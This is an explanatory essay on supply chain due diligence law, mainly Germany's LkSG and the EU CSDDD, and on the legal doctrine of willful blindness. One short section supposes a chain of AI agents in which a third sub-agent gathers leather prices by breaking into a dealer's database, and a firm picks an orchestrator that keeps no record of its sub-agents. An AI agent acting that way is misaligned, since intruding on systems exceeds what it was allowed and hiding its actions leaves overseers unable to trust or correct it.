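# Due Diligence Duties Triggered by Knowledge and the Incentive Toward Willful Blindness

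## Due diligence duties that begin when a company knows of a problem

Supply chain due diligence laws require large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage among their suppliers, and to act on what they find. For suppliers several steps up the chain, some of these laws require a company to investigate or act only once it has a specified degree of knowledge that something is wrong. The obvious weakness of such a duty is that a company has some control over what it knows.

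In a hypothetical case, a German manufacturer of leather work boots buys stitched uppers from a factory in Portugal, under a contract that covers price, quality and working conditions. The factory buys its leather from a dealer, who buys from several tanneries, one of them in South Asia. At that tannery, children of twelve and thirteen haul wet hides out of vats of lime and chromium salts. The manufacturer has a contract only with the Portuguese factory, and nobody at its head office has heard of the tannery. Whether German law requires the manufacturer to do anything about those children depends largely on what it knows.

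### What due diligence means here

Due diligence in supply chain law is a standing duty with several parts, whereas in ordinary business it means the checks a buyer makes before signing a deal. BAFA, the federal office that enforces the German law, lists the parts as a system for managing and analysing risks, a policy statement, preventive measures, immediate remedies where the company identifies a violation, a complaints procedure, and documentation and reporting. For the boot manufacturer, this might mean working out which of its materials come from dangerous trades, banning child labour in its contracts, moving any children it finds in a workshop into school, and keeping a record of all this.

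Germany's supply chain law requires companies to make all appropriate efforts, and a company that has done so does not face prosecution if a violation still happens, according to the German government's guide to the law, CSR in Deutschland's *FAQ on the Supply Chain Act*. Which efforts are appropriate depends on the company's size, the nature of its business and its proximity to the supplier. A company may address its main risks first.

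A direct supplier has a contract with the company. An indirect supplier is further up the chain and has none. The contract alone determines which kind a supplier is, even if the goods travel by another route. If the leather dealer shipped hides straight to the boot manufacturer's warehouse at the Portuguese factory's request, the dealer would still be an indirect supplier. The one exception is that if a company improperly rearranges its contracts to escape its duties, for instance by placing a shell company between itself and a supplier, the law treats that supplier as a direct one. The drafters therefore foresaw that companies might manipulate the distinction, but the exception does not cover a company that simply never asks where its leather comes from, because that company has not rearranged anything.

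Serious abuses often happen far up the supply chain from the buyer. Much of the hazardous and badly paid work is at the start of the chain, in mining, farming and the rough processing of raw materials. A lot of it happens in small workshops, in countries with few labour inspectors. Dealers mix goods from many sources, so the origin gets lost, and the buyer's audits tend to stop at the businesses it has contracts with.

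SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, looked at who supplies major European supermarkets. It found that a law focused on direct suppliers would miss most of the supplying companies in countries with high human rights risks, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Presumably the supermarkets often contract with importers and packers closer to home. The pattern is not universal, since a clothing brand may well contract directly with a sewing factory where conditions are terrible.

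### The German act and the EU directive

Germany passed its Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) in 2021, after first trying voluntary commitments. A 2020 survey had shown that less than a fifth of companies with more than 500 employees were meeting the government's expectations. The act has applied since 2023 to companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany and since 2024 to those with at least 1,000, which brings the total to roughly 5,000 companies. The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) can investigate them and impose fines.

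The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) entered into force in July 2024. It binds companies only once member states write it into national law, which national authorities then enforce. Before that could happen, the EU amended it through a directive called Omnibus I, which took effect on 18 March 2026. The CSDDD now covers only companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion. SOMO counts 2,907 such companies in 1,447 corporate groups, a third of which have their headquarters outside the EU, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law.

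The German act is in force but only weakly enforced. According to *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026), a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the economics ministry instructed BAFA in September 2025 to pursue only "serious" violations, and since that November companies have had no online form for filing their annual reports. The government also wants to abolish the reports. The bill to amend the act, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes*, would reduce the reporting duty to keeping internal records. The Bundestag debated the bill in January 2026 but had not voted on it by mid-August, when ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* appeared. The economics ministry told ZDF that BAFA's supply chain division had filled 83 of its 101 posts, and that only 38 of those posts served supply chain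 control.

A larger change may follow, because in July 2026 the governing coalition announced in *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (Bundesregierung, 2026) that it would adopt the CSDDD without additions and cut the German scope to the EU thresholds that autumn. The labour ministry would take charge of enforcement. *Reformpaket der Koalition* (Van Rinsum, 2026) described this as a defeat for the Social Democrats, the smaller coalition partner, and put the number of companies still covered at 150. A legal opinion published by Oxfam attributes the same figure to the federal government, for companies with headquarters in Germany. The lawyer Robert Grabosch (2026) estimates 276 in *Umsetzung der Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive nach der Omnibus-I-Richtlinie*, an opinion for a campaign alliance. On either number, the act would no longer cover about 95% of the companies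 now under it.

### Three ways to write the duty

A legislator who wants the boot manufacturer to address problems at the tannery has to decide when the duty to do so begins. The law can require the manufacturer to trace every hide to its tannery and examine each tannery, even if nothing suggests a problem.

The law can instead require companies to look for problems where risk is high. The manufacturer would start from general information, notice that tanning is hazardous and that some of its leather comes from places where many children work, and investigate those parts of its supply chain closely. It could do little checking of the Austrian firm that makes its shoelaces.

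The law can instead require a company to act only after it learns of a problem. The manufacturer may then leave the tannery unexamined until it hears of one through a newspaper story, a complaint or a tip.

Under the German act, the manufacturer must analyse risks in its own business and at the Portuguese factory without any prompting. For the dealer and the tannery, which are further removed from the company, its duty to act begins when it has actual indications that suggest a violation. The act calls this threshold substantiated knowledge, and it is well below certainty. Once the manufacturer has such indications, it must act without undue delay.

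The CSDDD bases the due diligence duty on risk, wherever in the chain the risk lies. The European Commission's February 2025 draft of Omnibus I would have focused the duty on direct suppliers, but Parliament put the risk-based approach back and the final deal largely kept it. The first step is a scoping exercise, in which companies use reasonably available information to find general areas of high risk. Grabosch reads this as a real change for German companies, because it obliges them to address risks beyond their direct suppliers. The coalition's July programme would similarly tie checks on indirect suppliers to information that a company can get with reasonable effort.

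### Why wait for knowledge?

The case for waiting rests on cost, leverage and legal certainty, and none of these is a mere excuse.

Tracing a supply chain can be expensive because the number of firms multiplies at each step. Suppose a manufacturer has 500 direct suppliers, and every supplier has 50 suppliers of its own. That gives up to 25,000 firms at the second step and 1.25 million at the third. The true number is smaller because many firms share suppliers, but the manufacturer cannot know how much smaller until it has done much of the tracing. The German definition of a supply chain is also broad enough to include an industrial company's office supplies. Small suppliers bear part of the cost too, since they have to answer the questionnaires.

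A company's leverage depends on what its contracts allow. The manufacturer can demand an audit of the Portuguese factory, insist on a code of conduct, and threaten to buy elsewhere. It has no such rights against the tannery. It can ask the factory to ask the dealer, but the dealer may regard the names of its tanneries as a trade secret. The German act explicitly varies a company's obligations with its ability to exert influence, from its own business through its contractual partners to everyone beyond them.

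Another argument for tying duties to knowledge is legal certainty. A company facing large fines wants to know in advance what it must do, and "investigate what you have been told about" is a clearer instruction than "investigate enough". It also seems unfair to punish a company for failing to find something that was hard to find. EU lawmakers still appeal to legal certainty. Grabosch, who thinks Omnibus I may be partly unlawful, reports that its recitals rely mainly on the aims of reducing administrative burden and avoiding legal uncertainty. He thinks this falls well short of a justification, because the EU did not show that milder measures, such as clearer guidance or simpler supervision, would have been insufficient.

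Defenders of the trigger can add that companies often learn of problems without looking for them. Journalists and trade unions publish what they find, and the German act requires companies to run a complaints procedure that is open to people who work at indirect suppliers. This helps less in the boot case. To complain, a child in the tannery, or the child's parents, would have to know that the leather ends up with a particular company in Germany, which is unlikely because the dealer mixes hides.

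A duty that begins only with knowledge may reward ignorance of the abuses the law exists to stop. A company that looks and finds children working in a tannery takes on costs that a company that never looked can avoid.

The weight of this objection depends on how companies behave and on what the law counts as knowledge. Some reasons for waiting answer it better than others. Cost is a strong argument against searching everywhere, but a much weaker one against searching where risk is high, because the manufacturer would then check a handful of leather sources instead of a million firms. Focusing on direct suppliers may not save much either. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that critics of the Commission's draft saw a "bitter irony" in this focus, because it had brought a greater risk of box-ticking and bureaucracy in Germany. Cost also depends on how many companies share the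 work. Grabosch points out that if 95% of the companies now under the German act leave it, those that remain can no longer assume that their suppliers are doing their own checks.

The lack of a contract limits what a company can do about the tannery more than what it can find out. The company can read country reports, check trade data and ask the Portuguese factory a few questions without a contract with the tannery. Legal certainty is probably the best of the three arguments, but the company gets that certainty and BAFA does not. To impose a fine, BAFA has to establish what information the company had and when.

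### The same choice when AI agents delegate

AI systems can now pass work along chains of their own. An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task and delegates parts of it to other agents, called sub-agents, which another company may control. Suppose the boot manufacturer uses an orchestrator to find cheaper leather. The orchestrator asks another firm's sub-agent to collect prices, and that sub-agent hands some of the work to a third agent, which gets its prices by breaking into a dealer's database. The manufacturer receives a table of prices that shows no sign of the break-in, just as a finished boot doesn't show who tanned its leather.

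Rules for this arrangement must specify when the manufacturer's duty to check begins. The manufacturer could be required to inspect every sub-agent, only those with risky tasks or sensitive access, or none until there is a sign of misconduct. Inspection takes time and computing power, and the other firm may not allow it, so the reasons for waiting in the leather case also apply to software. The worry about willful blindness applies too, because a company that is responsible only for what it knows has a reason to choose an orchestrator that keeps no record of what its sub-agents did.

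## Willful blindness and how it differs from ignorance, suspicion and negligence

The boot manufacturer's head office may not know about the children at the tannery because it has never heard of the place, because it heard a rumour and didn't follow it up, or because it deliberately avoided finding out more. Courts treat these situations differently, and how they distinguish them partly determines whether a company can escape a knowledge-triggered duty by not looking.

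The leading cases on willful blindness are American and English, and concern smuggled drugs, a copied deep fryer and a burnt ship. They do not bind BAFA or German courts, but they are the best place to start because English and American judges have dealt with deliberate ignorance since the nineteenth century.

### From knowledge to innocent ignorance

Suppose children do work at the tannery, and a purchasing manager at the boot manufacturer orders the uppers made from its leather. The manager could be in any of six positions.

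| State | What the person believes | What the person does | The purchasing manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The fact is true, and it is | Nothing further | Has read an inspection report that describes the children |
| Suspicion | The fact may be true | Nothing further | Has heard a rumour at a trade fair |
| Recklessness | There is a substantial risk that the fact is true | Goes ahead without a good enough reason | Takes the rumour seriously and renews the order anyway |
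| Willful blindness | The fact is probably true | Deliberately avoids confirming it | Has heard about the children from two reliable people, and tells the dealer not to send the inspection report |
| Constructive knowledge | Possibly nothing at all | Fails to make a check that a reasonable person would have made | Never opens the inspection reports that come with each delivery |
| Innocent ignorance | Nothing that points to the fact | Makes reasonable checks, or has no reason to make any | Has read the reports, which were thorough and showed nothing wrong |

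Knowledge in criminal law requires a true belief, as the legal scholar Kenneth Simons (2022) explains in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, but the person need not be thinking about it at the time. Simons imagines a driver who put a loaded gun in his briefcase a few minutes before setting off. He seems to know he is carrying it even when his mind is on something else. If he loaded the gun a year ago and has forgotten, he presumably does not know. By the same reasoning, a manager who read the inspection report last week knows about the children in every meeting since, while one who read it years ago and has truly forgotten it does not.

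Suspicion matters mainly as an ingredient of recklessness and willful blindness. Under the Model Penal Code, an American model statute that many states have drawn on, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) says that English law also requires awareness of the risk, so inattention alone is not recklessness there. A manager who keeps ordering for a month while investigating the rumour may not be reckless, because the risk may be justifiable, for instance if a sudden stop would put the Portuguese factory out of business.

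A negligent person should have been aware of a risk but was not. Some laws treat that person as having known about it, which is called constructive knowledge. Willful blindness requires the person to have believed something, while negligence and constructive knowledge do not. A manager who has never thought about the tannery can therefore have constructive knowledge of the children but cannot be willfully blind to them.

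Simons describes willful blindness as "recklessness plus". The willfully blind person is less sure of the fact than someone who knows it, and has deliberately avoided becoming surer. A reckless person who could not have checked, or who was afraid to, is not willfully blind.

### What the courts require

In the best-known American case of willful blindness, a stranger in a Tijuana bar offered to sell marijuana to Charles Jewell and a friend, then offered them $100 to drive a car into the United States. The friend refused. Jewell looked the car over, saw nothing worrying, and reasoned that the police wouldn't find anything either, as Agule recounts in *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant*. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat.

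In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the defendant said he had not known about the marijuana hidden in the car he was driving. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him anyway if his ignorance came "solely and entirely" from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The jury convicted him, and nine of the thirteen Ninth Circuit judges who heard the appeal upheld the conviction. They reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that people commonly say they "know" things they are not absolutely certain of. They also worried that if deliberate ignorance were a defence, drug traffickers "would make the most of it".

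Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on the Ninth Circuit, dissented with three colleagues. He imagined a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother hands over a gift-wrapped package. The child may firmly intend to take it home without learning what is inside, but is innocent because nothing suggests that it contains drugs. Avoiding the truth is therefore culpable only in someone who already thinks the truth is probably bad. The court's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, largely meets this objection. Jurors must find that the defendant was aware of a high probability of the fact and deliberately avoided learning the truth. They may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed the opposite, or was simply "negligent, careless, or foolish".

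The US Supreme Court adopted a similar test in the patent case *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The French company SEB had patented a deep fryer that stays cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong, where the fryers carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but didn't mention that it had copied SEB's fryer. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and reported no infringement, and Pentalpha began selling its fryers to an American company. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe the patent, a claim that requires knowledge of the infringement.

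Under the Court's test, a defendant is willfully blind only if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court rejected the lower court's standard, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, as too weak, because a known risk falls short of a high probability and indifference involves no active effort. Pentalpha still lost under the stricter test. The justices found its silence towards its own lawyer especially telling, and could think of no motive for it except to prepare a claim of plausible deniability.

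According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, this was the first time the Court had held that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, and the standard could extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, was alone in dissenting, and argued that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy.

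English judges speak of "blind-eye knowledge", a phrase that recalls Admiral Nelson, who put his telescope to his blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen to avoid seeing what he knew was there. The main authority is the House of Lords' *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001). In May 1990 a fire broke out in the engine room of the Star Sea, a cargo ship. The crew's extinguishers failed, and the master waited about two and a half hours before using the carbon dioxide system, which also failed to put the fire out. The insurers argued that the owners had blind-eye knowledge that defective dampers and an incompetent master made the ship unfit for sea.

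The Lords rejected the argument. Lord Clyde said that a person must at least suspect a truth that they do not want to know and refuse to investigate, and the trial judge had not found that the owners suspected either problem. The case digest *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd and Others* reproduces Lord Scott's formula, which combines a suspicion that certain facts may exist with a decision to take no step to confirm them.

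As worded, the English test is easier to meet than the American one, because it requires only a suspicion and a decision to do nothing, rather than a belief in a high probability and a deliberate action. The insurers still lost because the suspicion must be specific, and Lord Clyde found no suspicion that the master was incompetent in the respect that mattered.

American courts disagree about both requirements. Few have said how high a "high probability" is. Simons thinks the drafters of the Model Penal Code, which uses the phrase, meant more than 50%. In an excerpt from *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), Alexander Sarch, a legal philosopher who prefers the term "willful ignorance", describes someone who believes there is a 30 or 40% chance that a suitcase contains drugs and deliberately avoids finding out. He thinks this person is plainly willfully ignorant.

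The disagreement about conduct matters more for companies, which can usually stay ignorant by doing nothing. *Global-Tech* seems to require active steps, such as destroying documents or telling others not to inquire. The Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, has also accepted purely psychological avoidance, in which a person cuts off their normal curiosity "by an effort of will". Simons worries that prosecutors might then need to show only that the defendant decided not to ask. But the Seventh Circuit has also held that a man who smuggled cash into Mexico was not willfully blind to the drug trade behind it merely because he did not ask where the money came from, since he had no need to know. In another case, it warned that the line between avoidance and mere indifference is already thin.

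The First and Eleventh Circuits also appear to require that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defence later, while the Ninth Circuit does not. This motive requirement could decide the case of a company that avoids an audit mostly to save money.

### Is willful blindness as bad as knowledge?

The usual justification for treating willful blindness as knowledge is that the two are equally blameworthy. Sarch tests this idea with the example of a car company's head who suspects that middle managers are faking emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead, never to mention the matter to him again, and to avoid discussing it with engineers who might know something. The tests turn out to be fake. It would be strange if he could defend himself by saying that he had only suspected the fraud.

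Sarch nevertheless thinks that courts apply the doctrine too widely. His argument, as Agule summarises it, starts from the premise that anyone who realises a planned action endangers legally protected interests has a duty to look into the danger before acting. The head of the car company breaches this duty and also goes ahead with the risky action. Both wrongs show disregard for the same interests, so the blame for them can be combined, and the total is sometimes as great as the blame for acting with knowledge. That equivalence is most plausible when the inquiry would have been easy and there was no legally recognised reason to avoid it. Sarch's own version of the principle, quoted in Webster (2021), therefore covers only sufficiently culpable forms of willful ignorance.

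People can have good reasons not to find out. In one American case, a driver said she began to suspect there were drugs in her car only when she was already on a highway and could not safely stop. Simons, citing legal scholar Deborah Hellman, gives another example of a lawyer who has a professional duty not to probe a client's planned testimony. A purchasing manager might likewise hold back questions that would expose a worker who had spoken out at the tannery, at least until there was a safer way to ask them.

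Agule doubts that courts should treat people as having known what they did not know. If recklessness is a crime, a court could convict the person of recklessness and treat the deliberate avoidance as a reason for a heavier sentence. If it is not, as seems to have been the case for Jewell's offence, treating the person as having known turns conduct that was not criminal into a crime, with little warning to ordinary people.

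Agule also thinks that Sarch's way of combining blame covers too many cases. Suppose Jewell had picked up the car in Ensenada, more than 100 kilometres from the border, with no way to find the drugs hidden in it. Suppose also that he had thought several times during the drive that the car probably contained drugs, and had kept driving each time. His repeated choices might together make him as blameworthy as if he had known, but he never avoided finding anything out, and it seems wrong to convict him of a crime that requires knowledge.

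Simons accepts the willful blindness doctrine in principle but wants courts to narrow it sharply, or to suspend it until research shows that juries can apply it accurately and consistently. His worry about juries seems reasonable, because so much depends on a person's decision not to ask.

These objections are weaker against a supply chain duty than against a prison sentence. Such a duty initially requires only that the company investigate, and a manager who believes that children probably work at a supplier has little reason to object to having to find out. The objection about fair warning is stronger when an authority such as BAFA fines a company for not having acted, because the company needed to be able to tell at the time that its suspicion was enough to trigger the duty.

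### Whose mind is the company's?

All these tests assume a single person who believes something and then avoids confirming it. In a company, different people may hold the information, form the belief and make the decision.

Suppose a clerk in a boot company's finance department sees a tannery's name on shipping papers. The company's sustainability officer has read a charity's report about children working at that tannery, but doesn't know that the company uses its leather. Neither knows that the company's boots contain leather from a tannery that employs children. The law needs rules of knowledge attribution to decide whether the company counts as knowing what the clerk or the officer knows. It needs a further rule, on aggregation, to decide whether the two employees' knowledge can be combined.

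*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) describes two main approaches in common law countries to determining what a company knows. Under the identification doctrine, the company knows what its "directing mind and will" knows, which usually means its senior managers, so what the clerk and the officer know would probably not count. The collective knowledge doctrine adds together what different employees know, so the company would know about the children even though nobody in it does.

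According to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an article in the University of Chicago's law review, most US appeals courts have adopted some form of the collective knowledge doctrine, but it is controversial and courts rarely apply it. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also finds that judges have been sceptical whenever the doctrine would directly affect liability. An American prosecutor therefore could not count on combining the clerk's knowledge with the officer's.

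It is hard to say where adding up a company's knowledge should stop, which is one reason for caution. NYU's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* points out that any set of facts supports infinitely many inferences, so a company that knew everything its information implied would be logically omniscient. In the boot case the inference is short, but someone still has to connect a name on a shipping document with a name in a report, and in a company with thousands of suppliers, perhaps no one has.

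Without aggregation, however, a company can easily arrange to remain ignorant. Diamantis warns in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* that corporations can spread information so thinly among employees that it is never "known". He also notes that compliance and audit programmes help a company prevent crime but can also produce the knowledge that makes otherwise lawful conduct criminal.

Willful blindness is harder still to aggregate, because it requires both a belief and a deliberate act. A buyer may suspect the tannery and do nothing, while a lawyer who has never heard of the tannery sets up a policy that keeps audit reports away from buyers. The buyer has the belief and the lawyer performs the act, so neither is willfully blind. A court would have to combine one employee's belief with another's purpose to find the company willfully blind. This resembles the "collective intent" theory that Covington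 describes, which goes beyond pooling employees' knowledge and assigns the company a culpable state of mind that none of them had.

To get around this problem, Sarch argues that when employees culpably keep others in the company ignorant, the law should attribute the missing knowledge to the company. This would put the focus on how information moves through the company, which is easier to document than what a manager was thinking.

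### Five cases

Suppose a worker at the tannery writes to the manufacturer's complaints address, and nobody reads the message. If it sits in a neglected inbox, no one has formed a belief about the tannery, so no one is willfully blind. Sarch treats someone who meant to look into a question but forgot as negligent at most. Constructive knowledge fits the neglected inbox well, since reading the complaints it has invited is about the least one can expect of a company. If the subject line mentions children at the tannery, and the manager guesses what the message says and leaves it closed, the case is much closer to willful blindness. Under the stricter American view, though, leaving a message unopened might still not count as a deliberate action.

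In the second case, an employee returns from a visit and warns that the dealer's tanneries probably use child labour, and the management cancels an audit it had already booked. Provided that the managers believed the warning, this is the clearest example of willful blindness among the five, because cancelling the audit is a definite act that comes straight after the warning. The managers may say that they cancelled it to save money. Sarch notes that most courts require that the person aimed to stay ignorant, while some seem to accept that the person knew they would stay ignorant as a result. The managers' argument could succeed in a court that requires the aim, but not in one that accepts the knowledge, and it becomes much less convincing if they also told the employee to stop talking about the trip.

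Now suppose that the company commissions audits but has every report sent to its lawyers, so the purchasing manager never sees one. Lawyers who read the reports know about the children, and if their knowledge counts as the company's, nobody needs to prove willful blindness. Otherwise, the result depends on why someone set up this arrangement. A compliance officer who did so after an alarming first report on the tannery had both the belief and the purpose that willful blindness requires, whereas one who did so years earlier as general policy had no belief about this tannery. Sarch's proposed change to the law would still cover the company if that policy was a culpable way of keeping buyers ignorant.

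A company that searched competently and found nothing is innocently ignorant, even if children were working at the tannery. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, its honest belief that no children worked there would rule out a finding of knowledge. But the search has to be honest. Jewell's quick look at the car did not protect him, and neither did the clean opinion Pentalpha got from a lawyer from whom it had withheld relevant facts. A manufacturer that hires an auditor but withholds the names of the tanneries it is worried about is in much the same position as Pentalpha.

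The last company has never mapped its supply chain, because mapping costs money. It is probably the most common of the five, and it usually escapes a finding of willful blindness. Nobody at its head office has heard of the tannery, so nobody there believes that children probably work in it or is avoiding confirmation of that belief. An English judge drew this distinction in *The Gloria*, a 1935 shipping case. A shipowner might count as having known that his ship was unseaworthy if he had reason to believe it was and deliberately refrained from an examination that would have confirmed it, but not if he merely failed to take precautions against the possibility.

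One could object that the company knows that tanning often involves child labour. Suppose its leather comes from 40 tanneries in a region where one tannery in ten employs children. If the tanneries are independent, the chance that at least one of the 40 employs children is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%. For any particular tannery, the chance is 10%. Whether there is a "high probability" therefore depends on whether the relevant fact is child labour somewhere in the supply chain or at a particular tannery.

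The leading cases all concerned something specific, such as the contents of one car, the patent on one fryer or the condition of one ship. A court that followed them would probably look for a belief about a particular supplier. Even if it accepted a belief about the whole supply chain, someone at the company would still have to hold that belief. A company that has never looked into its leather supply may not know how many tanneries it uses or how common child labour is among them.

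A company that stops mapping its supply chain at the first bad sign is still willfully blind if it believes the problem is real and stops to avoid confirming it. Sarch (2017) argues in *Beyond Willful Ignorance* that criminal law has too few tools against people who recklessly, though not deliberately, let their ignorance continue, and proposes that doing so repeatedly could sometimes count as knowledge. This might cover a company that recognises the risk in its leather every year but keeps putting off the mapping. Only a rule based on what companies should have known could cover one that never considered the risk.

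The doctrine of willful blindness would add little to the German act. A manager who believes that children probably work at the tannery will almost always have substantiated knowledge already, whatever the manager avoids reading afterwards. Unless general reports about its trade or region are enough, a company that never mapped its supply chain has neither the belief nor the substantiated knowledge, so it owes the children at the tannery no more than a company that searched carefully and found nothing.

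## Why a knowledge trigger can reward not looking

Searching a supply chain for abuses costs money and may uncover problems that cost far more to fix. Under a knowledge trigger, a company that cared only about its costs would therefore prefer not to search. German campaigners raised this objection before the supply chain act passed, and at least one lawyer who advises companies on the act says some now choose not to search.

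### Who made the criticism

The German cabinet approved the bill on 3 March 2021. Later that month, the Initiative Lieferkettengesetz's *Rechtliche Stellungnahme zum Regierungsentwurf „Gesetz über die unternehmerischen Sorgfaltspflichten in Lieferketten“* (2021) warned that the bill would give companies an incentive to close their eyes to possible violations, because the less a company knew about the risks in its supply chain, the fewer duties it would have to prevent or remedy them. The Initiative is an alliance of human rights groups, environmental associations, trade unions and church organisations that campaigned for a supply chain law. It wanted companies to analyse risks along the whole chain. As a fallback, it proposed extending the clause on indirect suppliers to companies that were "negligently ignorant", so that none could plead ignorance when there had been objective signs of a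 violation.

The alliance also argued that because a risk analysis is meant to discover violations, it makes little sense to begin one only after learning of a possible violation. This problem would remain even if every company had good intentions.

*Materialien zur öffentlichen Anhörung von Sachverständigen in Berlin am 17. Mai 2021* (2021) collects the written statements for the Bundestag labour committee's hearing on the bill, several of which contain versions of the criticism. The Initiative repeated its warning and added that "what a company does not know, it cannot manage". Markus Krajewski, a professor of international law, predicted that companies would stop assessing their whole supply chains and wait to see whether substantiated knowledge reached them. The German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) thought the bill put companies that already checked their whole chain voluntarily at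 a disadvantage and might weaken their motivation.

Markus Löning, a consultant and former human rights commissioner of the German government, thought the trigger was bad for companies too. A company that did only what the act required might overlook serious risks, and then face lawsuits, a damaged reputation or an American import ban.

Krajewski's prediction is easier to believe than the Initiative's, because it doesn't require anyone at the company to plan to stay ignorant. A purchasing department with a limited budget will spend it on the checks that the law requires, and the effect on the children at the tannery is the same as if the company had chosen not to look.

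The Bundestag passed the act on 11 June 2021 and kept the knowledge trigger. The Initiative Lieferkettengesetz's *Noch nicht am Ziel, aber endlich am Start* (2021) welcomed BAFA's enforcement powers but listed the limited duties towards indirect suppliers first among the act's weaknesses.

Four years later, Daniel Schönfelder (2025), a lawyer who advises and trains companies on due diligence, reported in *Lessons learned from Germany with impressions from Norway* that many approaches to the act concentrate on direct suppliers while "trying to avoid obtaining substantiated knowledge". He gives no figures, and the Initiative published his paper, so it is best read as testimony from someone close to the matter. Experiments and company data are a better test of how common such avoidance is.

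Schönfelder mainly criticised the European Commission's plan to add a similar trigger, "plausible information", to the CSDDD. The UN's human rights office also criticised the plan. Schönfelder argued that it would penalise the most careful companies, because those that analysed their whole supply chain were the most likely to find such information and take on extra duties. The Commission's own staff had acknowledged part of the problem, writing in a passage he quotes that companies might become less able to analyse risks systematically because media reports and complaints would drive more of what they did.

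### What business associations wanted

The Federation of German Industries (BDI) and the Confederation of German Employers' Associations (BDA) asked the Bundestag to confine the duties to direct suppliers, mainly citing cost and leverage. Some large companies have more than 100,000 direct suppliers, and the BDA put the number of firms further up the chain in the millions.

The BDA also wanted a higher threshold for knowledge. It asked lawmakers to delete the words "possible" and "without delay" from the clause on indirect suppliers, and to require signs of a violation that was imminent or had already occurred. It feared that campaign groups could otherwise send companies so many reports that the companies would suddenly have duties towards more suppliers than they could handle.

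Neither association's statement addressed the argument about incentives, though their proposals would have changed those incentives considerably. If duties stopped at direct suppliers, the manufacturer could learn everything about the tannery without owing anything, so the law would no longer reward ignorance, but it would no longer help the children either. A higher threshold would still have rewarded ignorance, and it would have given companies more to avoid learning. A manufacturer that had heard a vague but credible warning could have left it alone, and would have had a reason not to check it, since checking might turn a possible violation into a definite one.

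Other requests would have made companies less likely to be penalized for a failure. The BDA opposed BAFA inspections without a specific reason, and the BDI wanted fines only for intent or gross negligence.

The Kiel Institute for the World Economy proposed that an EU authority investigate foreign firms and publish a blacklist of those that violate human rights. European companies could not trade with the listed firms, and the ban would apply along the whole supply chain. The institute's argument was mostly about cost, since one authority would replace many importers checking the same supplier. But the proposal would also partly solve the incentive problem, because a company can hardly avoid learning what is on a public list. It would work less well for suppliers that no authority had visited, such as a small tannery.

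### Five premises

The criticism is persuasive at first sight, but it depends on several assumptions about companies and the law. Spelled out, there are five:

1. A company's costs begin when it learns of a violation.
2. The company controls whether it learns.
3. The law does not penalise ignorance.
4. The news will not reach the company anyway.
5. Knowledge brings no benefit that offsets its costs.

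If all five were true, a company that cared only about money would never look. None is entirely true, and the strength of the incentive depends on how far each is from being true.

Once the manufacturer has substantiated knowledge about the tannery, the German act requires it to extend its risk analysis, preventive measures and remedies to the tannery. This burden may be modest, because the act requires only appropriate efforts. If a letter to the dealer were enough, the manufacturer would have little reason to avoid learning about the children, but the children would also gain little from its knowledge. The more a law demands of companies once they know of a problem, the more reason they have not to look for one, unless the law also penalizes ignorance.

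The BDA's fear of a flood of reports is a good objection to the idea that companies control what they learn, because anyone can write to the manufacturer about the tannery, and the company cannot undo receiving a credible report. But companies control some of what outsiders can find out. A campaign group can write to the manufacturer only if it knows where the manufacturer gets its leather. The Initiative told the Bundestag that the bill gave companies no incentive to disclose their supply chains, and a company worried about its duties might have a reason to keep its supply chain secret.

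Whether the law penalises ignorance depends on what counts as knowledge. If published reports about child labour in a region's tanneries amount to actual indications, a manufacturer that buys leather there may have substantiated knowledge even if it never looked. The Initiative expected that companies would often have such knowledge once an NGO had published a report. It still wanted the law to mention negligent ignorance, because a company might otherwise insist that it had never seen the report. Lawmakers can change this premise more directly than the other four.

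A company may also learn of problems without looking for them. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, called it a viable first step to give people at indirect suppliers access to complaints procedures, and thought that unions and employers' organisations could pass on what they knew. But it warned that forced and child labour would stay hidden if companies examined only their direct suppliers.

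According to the Initiative, an abuse triggers a duty only after somebody makes it public, somebody connects it with a German buyer, and the buyer hears about it. The chances of these steps multiply. If, to use invented figures, half of all abuses became public, half of those were connected with the right buyer, and the buyer heard about 80% of those, the buyer would learn of only 20% of all abuses. Even with a fairly active press and a working complaints address, a company could still not hear about most abuses.

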